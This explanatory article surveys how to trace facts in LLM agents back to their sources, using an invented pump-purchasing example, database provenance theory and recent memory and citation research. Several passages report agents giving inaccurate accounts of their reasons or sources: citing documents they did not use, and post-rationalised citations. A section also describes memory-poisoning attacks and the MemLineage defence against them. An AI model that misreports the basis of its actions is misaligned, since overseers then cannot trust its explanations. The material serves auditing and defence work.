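# Tracing individual facts to their sources to explain what LLM agents do

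## What it means to trace one fact in an agent

An LLM agent is a program that lets a large language model (LLM) choose actions, such as searching a database or placing an order, and carries them out. Tracing a fact in an agent means finding out where one statement in the model's input came from, what happened to it on the way, and what difference it made to the action. The reasons for doing this are usually mundane, such as an accountant wanting to know why the company paid more than last time, or an engineer wanting to stop a mistake from recurring. Database researchers have worked on a version of the problem for about twenty-five years, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

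Here, a fact is a single statement that can be true or false by itself, such as "Supplier A's plant is closed until March".

### How a fact gets in, and where its source drops out

The programmer Simon Willison describes a coding agent as an "LLM + system prompt + tools in a loop", and agents for other kinds of work have much the same parts. The model is a large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed while the agent works, so any information about this week's suppliers has to reach the model as text. That text is the brief, which is everything the program places in the model's context for a task, including instructions, documents, tool results and items from memory. Memory is a store outside the model that persists between sessions, and the program retrieves items from it into the brief.

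*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the brief to the model, which returns either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call, for example to print a file. For a request, the program runs the tool, appends the request and the result to the brief, and queries the model again. The old brief is an exact prefix of the new one, so at each step the model rereads what it wrote before. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (He, 2026), a guide from the AI company Anthropic, lists what accumulates this way: tool results, user messages and the model's own reasoning. A guess the model made at the fifth step can still be in the brief at the twentieth, a few lines away from a supplier's price list.

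In this invented example, a company that makes pumps leaves its routine buying to an agent. On 8 January, a trade newspaper reporter writes that a fire has shut Supplier A's plant until March. Two days later, Supplier A's sales office emails customers that the plant is shut and will reopen in March. A model reads both texts and writes one line, "Supplier A's plant is closed until March", which the program saves to memory. On 3 February, a manager asks the agent for 500 seals within two weeks. The program retrieves the saved line and adds it to the agent's brief, along with the purchasing rules and two price lists. Supplier A is cheaper, but the agent orders from Supplier B. In the autumn, an accountant asks why.

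The article and the email are source records, which are originals that somebody has kept unchanged. The line is a derived fact, which is a fact that a model wrote from other material. The material it was written from, here the article and the email, are its parents. Its lineage is the chain of parents leading back to the source records. This chain is one step long, but a summary of summaries would have a longer one.

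Memory is only one place the agent could have learned of the closure. The manager could have typed it into the request, or a web search could have returned it as a tool result. The model could have inferred it at an earlier step, for example from an unanswered order, and then read its own conclusion back. The model could also have learned of it in training, in which case it might not appear in any document in the brief.

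An agent can lose a fact's source at nearly every step. When it summarises two documents in seven words, nothing in the summary marks which document contributed the closure and which the date. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing in agents, points out that if the program saves a memory without its source, anyone who checks it later has only the wording to go on. Updates can also remove the source. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), which describes a memory system centred on provenance, includes a table of other systems. For Mem0, which stores short extracted facts, the table reports that an update overwrites or deletes the old fact, and it lists provenance as "lost on update". This is a competitor's assessment, but overwriting a line in place would also remove any link to the January email. Even if the store keeps the link, the program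 may leave it out of the brief by pasting in only the sentence.

Facts also become harder to trace during long tasks. Every tool result in Codex carries an identifier that an investigator can use to match it to the call that produced it, until the conversation grows past a set length. Codex then compacts the conversation, replacing the accumulated items with a shorter list. Early versions replaced the history with a model-written summary. The current method, as Bolin describes it, returns a list that includes an encrypted item, which an outside reader cannot open. The developer may still have the full log on disk, but it no longer matches the text the model is reading.

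Last comes the order itself. It has fields for supplier, part and quantity, and none for the reason.

### Three questions about one line

The accountant's question contains three separate questions. The first is where the line came from. The answer is its provenance, the record of a fact's origin and what has happened to it since. The second is whether the source supports the line, meaning that it gives good reason to believe it. The third is whether the line influenced the order, meaning that without it the agent would have acted differently or been less likely to act as it did.

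In the story so far, the three answers agree. The line came from the article and the email, both support it, and without it the agent would have bought the cheaper seals. In cases like this, someone might find one answer and assume the other two.

Suppose instead that the reporter wrote only that the fire had shut one of the plant's two production halls until March, and the sales office wrote only of delays. The model shortened this to "closed". Supplier A's website carried a notice that the whole plant would stay shut until March, but neither the company nor its agent ever opened it. The manager wants the seals in May, and Supplier B is cheaper. The summary line still came from the article and the email, neither of which supports it, although the website notice does. The line did not influence the order, because the agent would still have bought from Supplier B on price without it. Asking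 where the line came from, what supports it and what led to the order now leads to different documents. An investigator who found the article, noticed the bad summary and stopped there would blame the summary for an order that the price lists explain.

Influence is harder to establish, because a model that receives the same brief twice may act in two different ways. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), on agents that reuse lessons from earlier runs, warns that causes are often implicit and that behaviour varies from run to run even without memory, so many cases show no link to any memory item. The definition therefore has to allow for "less likely" as well as "differently".

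### Why and where in a database

*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) draws a related distinction between two ways to trace the answer to a database query back to the source tables. Why-provenance identifies the source data that had some influence on the answer's existence. Where-provenance identifies the places in the tables from which the query took the answer's values.

| Row | Supplier | Part |
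|---|---|---|
| t1 | A | seals |
| t2 | A | valves |
| t3 | B | seals |

A query for suppliers that sell seals returns A and B. The why-provenance of "A" is row t1, because having that row in the table guarantees that A appears in the answer. Its where-provenance is only the supplier cell of t1, because the query copied "A" from that cell. The query included A because the same row contains "seals", but it did not copy that word into the answer.

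If the query instead asks for every supplier in the table, row t1 alone guarantees that A appears in the result, and so does t2 alone. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2007) calls such a sufficient set of rows a witness. Why-provenance records each witness separately, as {{t1}, {t2}}. An older method put every contributing row into a single set, {t1, t2}, so it could not show whether A needed both rows or either one was enough.

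The same difference matters to the purchasing agent, and a flat list of the line's two sources doesn't show it. Suppose the newspaper retracts its article. If the article and the email each reported the whole closure, the email still supports the line. If the article reported the closure and only the email gave the date, the line needed both sources, and the remaining one supports only the date.

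Why-provenance depends on how a query is phrased. When a query asks for every supplier with its part, the pair (A, seals) has the why-provenance {{t1}}. If the query also requires the table to contain some row for that supplier, the answer is always the same, because every row meets the condition by itself. But t2 can also serve as the "some row", so the why-provenance of (A, seals) grows to {{t1}, {t1, t2}}. Where-provenance changes too, because the name "A" now matches the supplier cells of both t1 and t2. Cheney and colleagues work through this case on a table of the same shape that holds numbers. They also describe how-provenance, a finer notation that writes the derivation as a polynomial. For the query with the added condition, the polynomial is t1² + t1·t2, meaning that the pair follows from t1 used twice, or from t1 together with t2.

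Buneman and colleagues solved part of this by keeping only the minimal witnesses, those that contain no smaller witness. Both phrasings then give {{t1}}, and any two equivalent queries have the same minimal witnesses.

All of this works because a query is a formal object, so a program can read the query and the tables and compute which rows and cells an answer came from. When a model condenses an article and an email into one line, there is no query to read. Where-provenance is affected most, because it follows copied values and a summary may copy very little. In the pump company example, the word "closed" appears in neither document. *Data Provenance*, a set of slides from May 2001 by the same three authors, observes that people typically lose provenance when they copy, transcribe or transform databases, and an agent with a memory routinely does all three.

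### Entities, activities and agents

*PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines a general vocabulary for provenance with three basic types. An entity is a physical, digital or imaginary thing with some fixed aspects, such as the article, the memory line or the order. An activity is something that happens over time and acts on or with entities, such as summarising the article or placing the order. An agent is anything that bears some responsibility for an activity, for an entity's existence or for another agent's activity. This meaning is broader than "LLM agent" and includes both the purchasing software and the manager it acts for.

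Activities use entities and generate new ones, and one entity can derive from another. These relations are easy to confuse. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas. The activity of painting used that colour and generated a picture, but people wouldn't normally say that the picture derives from the colour. Similarly, a model's brief contains many items that its output doesn't derive from. The program may supply forty items to the step that produces an order, and a log will show all forty as used.

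The standard requires some form of influence for a derivation to be genuine, but by design it gives no test for that influence. For an agent, most of the difficulty is in testing for it.

### Sorting the links in an agent's run

Wang and colleagues try to supply the tests. They represent a run as a graph, with texts and events as points and nine relations as the links between them. Some relations come straight from PROV, and others are stricter versions of PROV concepts. Two, Support and Contradict, have no PROV counterpart because PROV doesn't cover how the meanings of two texts compare. The nine relations are grouped into four families by the kind of evidence that establishes a link.

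| Family | Relations | How to establish a link | In the first version of the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic support | Support, Contradict, Invalidate | Read both contents and compare them | The email gives good reason to believe the line |
| Content derivation | Derive | Ask whether one text is a transformation of the other | The model wrote the line by summarising the article and the email |
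| Causal dependence | Trigger, Depend-on | Remove or change the item and run the agent again | Without the line, the order goes to Supplier A |
| Procedural dependence | Use, Generate, Update | Read the log | The program supplied the line to the step that wrote the order |

The difference between the two causal relations is useful to the accountant. Trigger concerns whether a step happened, while Depend-on concerns how it turned out. The manager's request triggered the order. The company needed seals regardless of the line about the plant, so that line only determined which supplier the order named.

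Separating the families lets an investigator record combinations that a single "source" link couldn't distinguish. In the second version of the purchase, the line derives from the article, but the article doesn't support it. Wang and colleagues identify this pattern, Derive without Support, with a familiar kind of hallucination in which the model misstates a real document, so that a citation leads to a real page that doesn't back the claim. A false memory can also cause an action without justifying it. If Supplier A writes on 1 February that it has reopened early, the new email contradicts the line. It also invalidates the line, because the email is later and at least as authoritative as the line's basis. The old line stays in the graph, marked as invalidated, and the accountant will need that record in the autumn.

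Support is the least clear-cut of the nine. By the survey's definition, a source supports a claim if taking the source as given raises the warrant for the claim above a threshold that the judges must fix beforehand. A lenient judge might decide that an email about "delays" supports "closed". The survey acknowledges this and recommends that anyone who reports support links also report how often the judges agreed.

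They also define a reduced graph, which keeps the support and derivation links and drops the causal and procedural ones. It adds a "candidate" link where content could have flowed from one text to another but nobody has yet judged support. Wang and colleagues point out that two runs have the same reduced graph if they base the same conclusions on the same documents, even when the agent called quite different tools. An auditor could learn from this graph that the article does not support the line, but not whether the line changed the order.

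How reliable each of these links is depends on how it is known. An instrumented link is one that the software around the model records as it runs, such as that a line was in the brief or that a call returned a particular result. An inferred link is one that a person or a model assigns afterwards, by judgement or experiment. A declared link comes from the agent itself, as when it tells the manager that it chose Supplier B because Supplier A's plant is closed. An agent can name a document that played no part in its choice and leave out the memory that did, and Wang and colleagues rank declared links lowest. They put the agent's written-out reasoning in the same class, since it is also text the model produced rather than an observation of the computation behind it.

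Use and Generate are always instrumented, but Depend-on can only be inferred, and Support is never directly observable, so it rests on a judge or on the agent's own word. No amount of detail in the log will therefore reveal influence or support. The survey recommends logging at the level of steps and spending the money on careful judges and the ability to re-run the agent. It argues this from the definitions, not from a trial of the two budgets, but the second version of the purchase supports the recommendation. The log shows the closure line in the brief, and the agent might well mention it in its message to the manager, but only a second run without the line reveals that the line made no difference.

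### Four ways to trace a fact

Cheney and colleagues divide database systems into eager ones, which carry provenance along while the query runs, and lazy ones, which work it out on request. Eager systems take extra time and storage, but they still work after the source is gone. Lazy systems need no change to the running software, but they fail if the source is unavailable. Agent builders face the same choice between recording provenance during a run and working it out later.

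They can have the program record the source when it writes a fact. *Agent Zero Memory*, for instance, attaches to each item its origin, its creation time and a pointer to the evidence. If the pump company had done this, the accountant could have opened the article and the email within a minute. Someone would still have to judge whether the model summarised them faithfully.

An investigator can instead start from the finished line and look for its source by comparing it with documents that the agent read or might have read. This works for agents that kept no links, and it also checks whether a document supports the line. However, the likely source it identifies is not always the actual one. In the second version of the purchase, the best match for the line is the website notice, which the agent never opened.

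To test whether the line influenced the order, we can remove the line from the brief, run the agent again, and see whether the order changes. Context attribution extends this test to the whole brief by estimating how much each part influenced an output. It addresses the accountant's question most directly.

Sometimes the agent avoids Supplier A even though no instruction, tool result or memory mentions a closure. The remaining place to look is the model's training data. An investigator can search it for passages about the fire, or use training-data attribution, which estimates which training examples influenced a model's output. The reporter's article may be among the results.

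## Recording the source when a fact is written

It is easiest to record where a line came from while the model is writing it. The program has just put the article and the email in the brief, so it only has to save their identifiers beside the new line. A day later, the program may have only the line, and matching its wording against possible sources is unreliable because the model could have drawn on any subset of the texts it was given. Zep (2026), which sells memory software for agents, makes this the main argument for its own design.

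Much of the research on persistent agents doesn't cover recording sources. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) coded 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions, a wider group than memory papers alone. Of these, 269 deal with retrieval and 153 with provenance. Most of the provenance work keeps static logs, which a program can't easily follow from one fact to the next. The searches deliberately favoured neglected topics such as deletion and permissions, so 153 in 435 may well overstate the share in the field. The survey also warns against waiting to record sources, because a summary that discards detail destroys the lineage needed later to delete or correct what came from a bad source.

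### Truth maintenance systems

The idea of storing a reason with every belief is about fifty years old. In *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving*, Doyle (1977) described a truth maintenance system, a program that attaches a justification to each conclusion another program, the problem solver, draws. When a belief changes, the system uses the justifications to find every other belief that depends on it and decides again whether to keep each one.

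A justification in Doyle's system can rest on what the program believes and on what it doesn't believe. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) sketches the usual form, which has two lists. The justification is valid as long as the program believes everything on the "in" list and nothing on the "out" list.

Suppose the pump company had used such a system. It holds the belief "Supplier A cannot deliver seals in February", with "Supplier A's plant is closed until March" on the in-list and "Supplier A has seals in a warehouse" on the out-list. The belief "Supplier A cannot deliver seals in February" is itself on the in-list of another belief, "Order from Supplier B". Then the sales office phones to say that there are 2,000 seals in a warehouse. The system records this as a belief, and because it is on the out-list, the justification fails and the system withdraws "Supplier A cannot deliver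 seals in February". It also withdraws "Order from Supplier B", which had no other justification. It keeps the belief that the plant is closed, which is still true. If the sales office rings back to say that another customer has bought the seals, the system restores both withdrawn beliefs, and the problem solver doesn't have to repeat its reasoning.

The system also rejects circular support, in which two beliefs justify each other with no other basis. That rule would be useful in an agent that rereads its own guesses.

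De Kleer objected that Doyle's system could hold only one consistent set of beliefs at a time, so it couldn't compare two plausible solutions. His own version labels each belief with the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows. Let R be the assumption that the January article is accurate and E the assumption that the January email is. If each text reported both the closure and the date, the label on "closed until March" is {{R}, {E}}. If the article reported the closure and only the email gave the date, the label is {{R, E}}. (The minimal witnesses in a database query have the same form.) When the newspaper retracts its article, the program looks for a set in the label that doesn't contain R. It finds {E} in the first label and nothing in the second.

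Contradictions do less damage in this arrangement. Suppose Supplier A emails on 1 February that it has reopened early, and let F be the assumption that this email is accurate. The plant can't be both open and closed, so if either January text is enough by itself to show that it is closed, the system marks {R, F} and {E, F} as inconsistent. It keeps both beliefs with their labels and drops only the conclusions that depend on both sides of the conflict.

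Both systems need the problem solver to report every inference and the beliefs it was based on. An LLM returns a line of text without such a report.

### A set of parents for each fact

Zep builds its memory with Graphiti, an open-source program that turns incoming material into a graph. This description is the vendor's own and includes no measurement of how often the recorded sources are correct.

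Graphiti first stores each chat message, piece of a document or data record exactly as it arrived. An LLM then extracts entities, such as people, companies or drugs, from these source records. The entities become the points of the graph, and facts are the links between them. Each fact is stored with the period during which it held. While it builds the graph, Graphiti ties every entity to all the source records that mention it, and gives every fact a list of the records that contributed to it. For the pump company, the fact would link Supplier A to its plant, and its list would contain the article and the email, either of which the accountant could open from there.

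An ordinary database might store a single source identifier with each fact. According to Zep, this works when a program copies one value from one place. But when an LLM combines an article and an email into one fact, that field can identify only one of the two sources.

Merging entities can also separate facts from their sources. When the system decides that "J. Smith" and "John Smith" are the same person, it combines two graph nodes whose facts came from different records. Zep says that the merged entity keeps the links from both, because dropping either set would leave facts in the graph that can't be traced to a source.

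Facts also go out of date, and a single pointer to the original source can't show what replaced them. Graphiti keeps the old fact, adds the record that ended it, and stores separately when the fact stopped being true and when the system recorded the change. Suppose Supplier A's email about reopening arrived on 1 February, the agent placed its order on the 3rd, and the memory system processed the email on the 4th. With both times on record, the accountant can see that the plant was open when the agent ordered, but that the agent's memory didn't yet contain the news.

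In Zep's main example, an agent retrieves the sentence "Patient has a penicillin allergy", which a model wrote by combining a hospital record, a laboratory report and something the patient typed in an intake chat. The sentence is the same whether a clinician recorded the allergy or the patient mentioned it in passing, but the agent can tell which if the three sources are attached. An administrator can tag each source record once, for instance as verified, and the tag is then visible on every fact derived from that record.

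Suppose the hospital record and the laboratory report are verified and the chat is not. Whether the allergy counts as verified depends on which mistake would be worse. Overlooking a real allergy could kill someone, so one verified parent should be enough. Zep adds that even an unverified report from the patient should block the prescription. For a fact such as "consent is on file for the procedure", the danger is in acting when it is false, so Zep recommends acting only if all the parents are verified. The software supports both tests, and each application can choose which to use.

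Adding a source that supports a fact can make the fact fail the "all parents" test. Suppose a signed form and a hospital record are both verified, and each is sufficient by itself to establish consent. If the patient then mentions in a chat that she signed the form, the chat becomes an unverified third parent and the fact fails the test, even though the evidence for it is no weaker. De Kleer's labels would avoid this because they record which sets of sources are sufficient. The program could then check whether at least one sufficient set consists entirely of verified sources. It can't do this with a plain list of parents, which doesn't record those sets.

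The same gap affects deletion. Under Zep's rule, deleting a source record removes a fact only if no remaining record supports it. If someone deletes the intake chat, the allergy stays because the other two records support it, while "Patient prefers contact by chat" disappears because the chat was its only source. This rule is sensible when each source record is enough to support the whole fact by itself. But if the article reported the fire and only the email mentioned March, deleting the email would leave "closed until March" in the memory with no source for the date.

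Zep mentions two further limits. Deleting a record doesn't rewrite the summaries of entities that other records still support, so a summary of the patient could still contain something from the deleted chat. Deleting a record also doesn't restore a fact that the record had ended. If the company deleted the email about reopening because it was a mistake, the closure would still count as over, whereas Doyle's system would have restored it.

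### Weighting the parents

Zep doesn't explain how Graphiti decides which of several texts in one extraction prompt a fact drew on. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, make that uncertainty part of the record by giving each parent a weight. Their system, MemLineage, is a defence against planted memories. It lets an agent go on recalling material from outside sources but stops that material from justifying sensitive actions, such as payments. Each memory is an entry with these fields:

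| Fields | What they hold |
|---|---|
| Identifier, time, one-time random number | What distinguishes this entry from every other |
| Content | The text of the memory |
| Writer | The user, an agent, a tool or an external party |
| Two hashes | Short fingerprints of the original data and of the context at the time of writing |
| Trust level | 0 to 3, where a higher number is less safe |
| Parents and weights | The entries in the context at the time, with a number from 0 to 1 for each |
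| Signature | A cryptographic seal over all the other fields |

The signature means that nobody can change the list of parents later without being detected. It also identifies who wrote the entry, but that is often the agent itself. The signature on "Supplier A's plant is closed until March" would be valid even if the article was unreliable, so the system has to check the entry's parents to judge whether to trust it.

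A parent in MemLineage is any entry that was in the context when the model wrote the new one. Ouyang and Hou compare three ways of setting the weights:

- The simplest gives every such entry a weight of 1. It catches every recorded parent that contributed and also many that did not.
- A second LLM can read the candidates and score how much each one shaped the new text. This takes an extra model call for every write.
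- With access to the model's internals, a program can add up its attention, the numbers that govern how strongly the model draws on each earlier piece of text as it writes. This requires a model whose weights are available.

The system then works out the trust level of the new entry, c, from its parents, p:

trust(c) = max over parents p of 1[w(p, c) > τ] × trust(p)

Here w(p, c) is the parent's weight, and τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The new entry therefore gets the worst trust level among the parents whose weight is above τ. Level 0 is for trusted material such as the user's instructions, 1 is for derived entries that count as trusted, 2 is for derived entries that count as untrusted, and 3 is for external material such as web pages.

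Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the model wrote the closure line with two entries in its context. The newspaper article has trust level 3 and a weight of 0.8, and the company's purchasing rules have trust level 0 and a weight of 0.1. Only the article's weight exceeds the threshold, so the article contributes 1 × 3, the rules contribute 0 × 0, and the line gets trust level 3. The purchasing agent could still read the line, but the system would not allow a sensitive action based on it without further approval.

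Longer chains are harder. For one test, Ouyang and Hou scripted weights that start at 0.9 and shrink by a factor of 0.7 at each step, as they might if a judge found the connection weaker each time. If an agent summarises a web article and then summarises that summary, these weights give the following result at a threshold of 0.3.

| Entry | Weight of its parent | Above 0.3? | Trust level |
|---|---|---|---|
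| Web article | none | n/a | 3 |
| Summary 1 | 0.90 | yes | 3 |
| Summary 2 | 0.63 | yes | 3 |
| Summary 3 | 0.44 | yes | 3 |
| Summary 4 | 0.31 | yes | 3 |
| Summary 5 | 0.22 | no | 0 |

The fifth summary has no parent above the threshold, and the system labels such entries as trusted. Its label moves from the worst level to the best in one step although nobody has checked anything, so "unknown" would be a more accurate label. Ouyang and Hou call the "trusted" default conservative because it doesn't assume an untrusted ancestor without evidence, but they allow operators to reverse it, which causes more false alarms. For five-step chains, they advise a threshold of 0.10 or less, rather than the 0.30 that a single-step test would have supported.

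They also prove that an untrusted label survives along any path on which every weight is above the threshold. The proof takes one link at a time. If a parent has level 2 or 3 and its weight is above the threshold, the formula gives the child at least level 2. The arithmetic is sound, but the guarantee is only as reliable as the weights, which are estimates.

In the main test, a version with signatures but no lineage stopped one of three kinds of planted memory, and the full system stopped all three. The test was scripted and used no real model, so it shows that the bookkeeping works but provides little evidence about whether a judge would assign the right weights. In a small test with a live model, on six banking tasks in a deliberately vulnerable setup, every attack succeeded without lineage and none succeeded with it.

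### Records of whole runs

Graphiti and MemLineage record what each memory was derived from, but much of what an agent does never becomes a memory. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) records the whole run as it happens. It extends the W3C vocabulary of entities, activities and agents with types for AI agents, tool executions and model calls. A developer adds a line of code to each tool and wraps the model in a recorder. The system then stores the prompt and response of every model call, along with the model's name and settings, and links them to the tool that made the call.

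Their example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. For each layer of the part, sensors send data to a physics simulation. The program scores several options for the next layer, and an agent that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o picks one. Each decision feeds into the next, so an early mistake could spread through the whole part. With the record, an engineer who notices a strange decision on layer 2 can open the exact prompt and response, trace the scores back to the sensor data, and list every later decision that used this one. The evaluation is preliminary. Souza and colleagues ran their queries on a workflow that imitates the printer's because the live connection from the sensors to the simulation wasn't finished. They report no error rates.

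This record covers more of the run than a list of parents does, but in less detail, because it links a decision to its whole prompt rather than to individual facts in that prompt. A forward search from layer 2 finds every decision the mistake could have reached, but doesn't show which ones the mistake changed.

*AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the links afterwards from ordinary logs, without a recorder. The program looks for identifiers, file names and web addresses that appear in the result of one tool call and again in the request for a later one, and treats each match as an exact link. Weaker evidence, such as a shared value or the name of a table column, produces only a candidate link. An LLM can then propose changes, and the program accepts those that refer to real items and keep them in chronological order. The exact links, the candidates and the LLM's edits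 stay distinguishable, so a reader can decide how much to trust each.

The rebuilt graph can be much clearer than the log. In one physics task, the log lists calculations in the order the agent ran them, while the graph shows that several constants feed into one intermediate value, which feeds into two separate energy calculations. To check the method, Wu and colleagues have marked 234 correct links by hand in ten logs. They call the first results promising, and a full evaluation is under way.

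The method should work best where an agent passes named things from one step to the next. On 3 February, the purchasing agent opens a file with Supplier B's prices and then places an order at one of those prices, so the price in the order can be matched to the file. The closure line can't be matched this way because its only effect on the order is that Supplier A isn't in it. The log of 3 February would show that the program retrieved the line from memory, but nobody could trace it further back unless somebody had stored its sources in January.

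### Passing the record between agents

Some companies divide work among several agents, each of which reads what the last one wrote. A fact's provenance then has to be passed on at every handover. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) measured what happens to a claim as it passes between agents, with and without a provenance record attached.

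The researchers took claims from FEVER, a large fact-checking dataset, choosing ones that the available Wikipedia evidence neither supports nor contradicts. They passed each claim through five agents in a row. Each agent was a fresh call to a model, told to write a concise "verified" summary for the next agent but given no new evidence. In some runs, the same model did all five steps, and the researchers tested five small open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters this way. In other runs, the five models took turns in a fixed order. The researchers ran each claim three times with different random seeds.

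In the text-only version, an agent saw just the previous agent's summary. In the other version it received a structured record with the claim, whether anything supports it, its source, the evidence and the history of earlier handovers, and it had to return a record of the same form. A separate language model then compared each output with the original claim in both directions, to see whether either one implied the other. The results after the fifth agent were:

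| After five agents | Same model, text only | Same model, with record | Mixed models, text only | Mixed models, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still means the same as the original | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Contradicts the original | 11.37% | 1.57% | 20.67% | 2.07% |
| Unsupported share of the content | 31.1% | 2.1% | 59.0% | 2.9% |

These differences are large, but the experiment can't show that provenance alone caused them, because the two versions differ in format as well as content. A model that has to fill in a field called "claim" may copy the original wording, while a model that writes a free summary will rephrase it. Cao and Dou leave testing the parts of the record separately to future work. The models are also small by current standards, and larger ones may distort claims less even without provenance.

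They also tested whether the agents kept the record intact. An output passed only if it met five conditions:

- The response was valid in format and contained a claim.
- The support status matched the one the agent had received.
- The source was the same.
- The evidence was still there.
- The history and the number of handovers were right for that stage.

When one model handled all five stages, between 84.32% and 93.57% of the outputs passed, depending on the stage. In the mixed runs, nearly all outputs passed at every stage except the fourth, which used Mistral 7B and where only 64.60% passed. The test compares each output with the record supplied at that stage and doesn't follow a single record from beginning to end, so the 99.93% pass rate at the fifth stage doesn't show that earlier failures were corrected. At most 64.60% of the mixed runs can have passed at every stage.

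A company could avoid much of this by having the program copy the record instead of the model. If the purchasing agent passes "Supplier A's plant is closed until March" to a second agent that plans production, the program can send the identifiers of the article and the email alongside the text, so the second model never has to write them and can't garble them. The program would still have to decide which parents to record for any new line the second model produces.

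### Unused parents and outdated sources

The most serious objection to recording parents is that a text can be in the brief without the model using it, and this applies to every system here that takes parents from the context. MemLineage's weights shorten the list of parents, but they are either assigned by another model or taken from attention, and neither method tests whether the line would have been different without the parent.

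Even so, a long list helps rule things out. In the second version of the purchase, a list of parents from January would immediately exclude the notice on Supplier A's website. The list also limits how many documents a person has to read, or how many a program has to remove when testing influence.

The list can be too short as well as too long, because a model may add details that were in none of the texts. In Cao and Dou's same-model runs without a record, 20.7% of the content was already unsupported after the first agent. A perfect list of parents would let a reader open them, find that such a detail is missing, and stop trusting it, though the list wouldn't explain where the detail came from.

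A source can also be authentic but out of date. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study agents that leave a team and return after the others have changed the plan. One agent returns with a travel itinerary that was correct when saved and is still relevant to the trip, but the team has since switched hotels. Even a perfect record of the itinerary's source would lead to a genuine booking at the wrong hotel. Their system, TRACE, therefore makes four separate checks before a returning agent may act on a memory: that the agent has permission to use it, that it is still current, that it applies to the task, and that it has a source. They state that the last check doesn't certify the source as true.

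How much such checks help depends on whether an update states what it replaces. An email that says "we have reopened" replaces the closure line directly. But suppose Supplier A writes that it now makes its seals at another site. The plant is still closed and the line is still true, but it is no longer a reason to avoid Supplier A. Xiong and colleagues call this implicit invalidation, and TRACE gained most in such cases. On a benchmark of them, its accuracy was 18.5 to 27.5 points higher than that of the best simpler method, depending on the model. On another benchmark, where updates stated what they replaced, TRACE brought no consistent gain, and an agent that started again from an empty memory had higher overall accuracy.

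In a smaller comparison on the implicit cases, CUPMem was the most accurate system, scoring 80.56% against 58.89% for TRACE, though it used more tokens. CUPMem revises stored memories when new information comes in, before anyone asks for them. This is a reason to do more at the time of writing than save the parents. For the pump company, that would mean comparing the email about the new site with the existing memories on the day the email arrives. The parent links would help find the lines that came from Supplier A's sales office, but a model or a person would still have to read those lines and notice that the closure no longer affects seals.

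## Identifying the source afterwards from the text

Recording parents means changing the agent, and a company can't always do that. It may have bought the agent from a vendor, or run it for a year before anyone asked about sources. But it usually has a transcript, which contains the documents the program supplied, the tool results and the model's replies. An investigator can look for the source of a sentence in the transcript among the texts that came before it. This doesn't require access to the model's weights, so it works on closed models, and it can run on another computer without delaying the agent.

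The drawback is that the investigator has to infer a fact's source from the wording instead of reading it from a record made at the time. Sometimes the model's text cites a source, and that citation is the natural place to start.

### Citations that the model writes

Developers usually get citations by asking for them in the prompt. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) gave a model a question and five numbered passages. (In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a program looks up documents and adds them to the brief before the model answers.) Their prompt told the model to use only the passages, end each sentence with exactly one passage number in square brackets, and reply "I don't know" if the passages didn't contain the answer.

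A developer can also change when the answer is linked to its sources. *A Dataset for Addressing Patient’s Information Needs*, on answering patients' questions from hospital notes, compares having the model cite as it writes, add citations in a later step, or write its answer only from a fixed set of sentences it is given.

The usual checks are citation recall and citation precision, which go back to ALCE, a 2023 benchmark. Recall is the share of claims that their cited sources support, and precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to. Another model now usually judges whether each source supports its claim. According to *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), small models built for this task match large ones at a fraction of the cost.

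*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) makes three checks on each citation in reports by agents that search the live web. An ordinary program first pairs the claims in a report with their links, fetches the pages and notes whether each link opens. An LLM then judges whether the page is about the same topic as the claim and, separately, whether it supports the claim's facts, numbers and dates.

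They tested eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google this way, along with three open ones. For all eleven, at least 94% of the links opened and at least 80% of the pages were relevant. The share that passed the fact check ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Some of the failures may come from the pairing rule, which applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, even if the citation was only for some of them.

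The fact-check scores also fell as the agents searched more:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, passed fact check | Claude Opus 4.6, passed fact check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The scores for links and topics stayed above 92% throughout, so a reader who only checked whether the linked pages looked right would have noticed nothing wrong.

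Medical answers have a similar problem. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, built SourceCheckup, a program that checks whether cited sources support the statements they are cited for, and ran it on seven models and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their cited sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one unsupported statement.

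Invented references, the best-known citation failure, are a separate problem. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,979 citations from a medical tool that retrieves its sources, and confirmed none as fabricated. The study didn't test whether the references supported the tool's claims.

### Whether the model used what it cites

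A citation can pass all these checks and still be wrong about where the answer came from. A model that is asked for the capital of Germany and given a page on Berlin may read the answer off the page, or it may recall the answer from training and then look for a page that agrees. The output is the same in both cases. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls the second case post-rationalisation. It defines a citation as correct if the document supports the statement, and as faithful only if the document also had a causal effect on the statement. By that standard, a citation that the model looks up after finishing the answer cannot be faithful, even if the document supports the answer.

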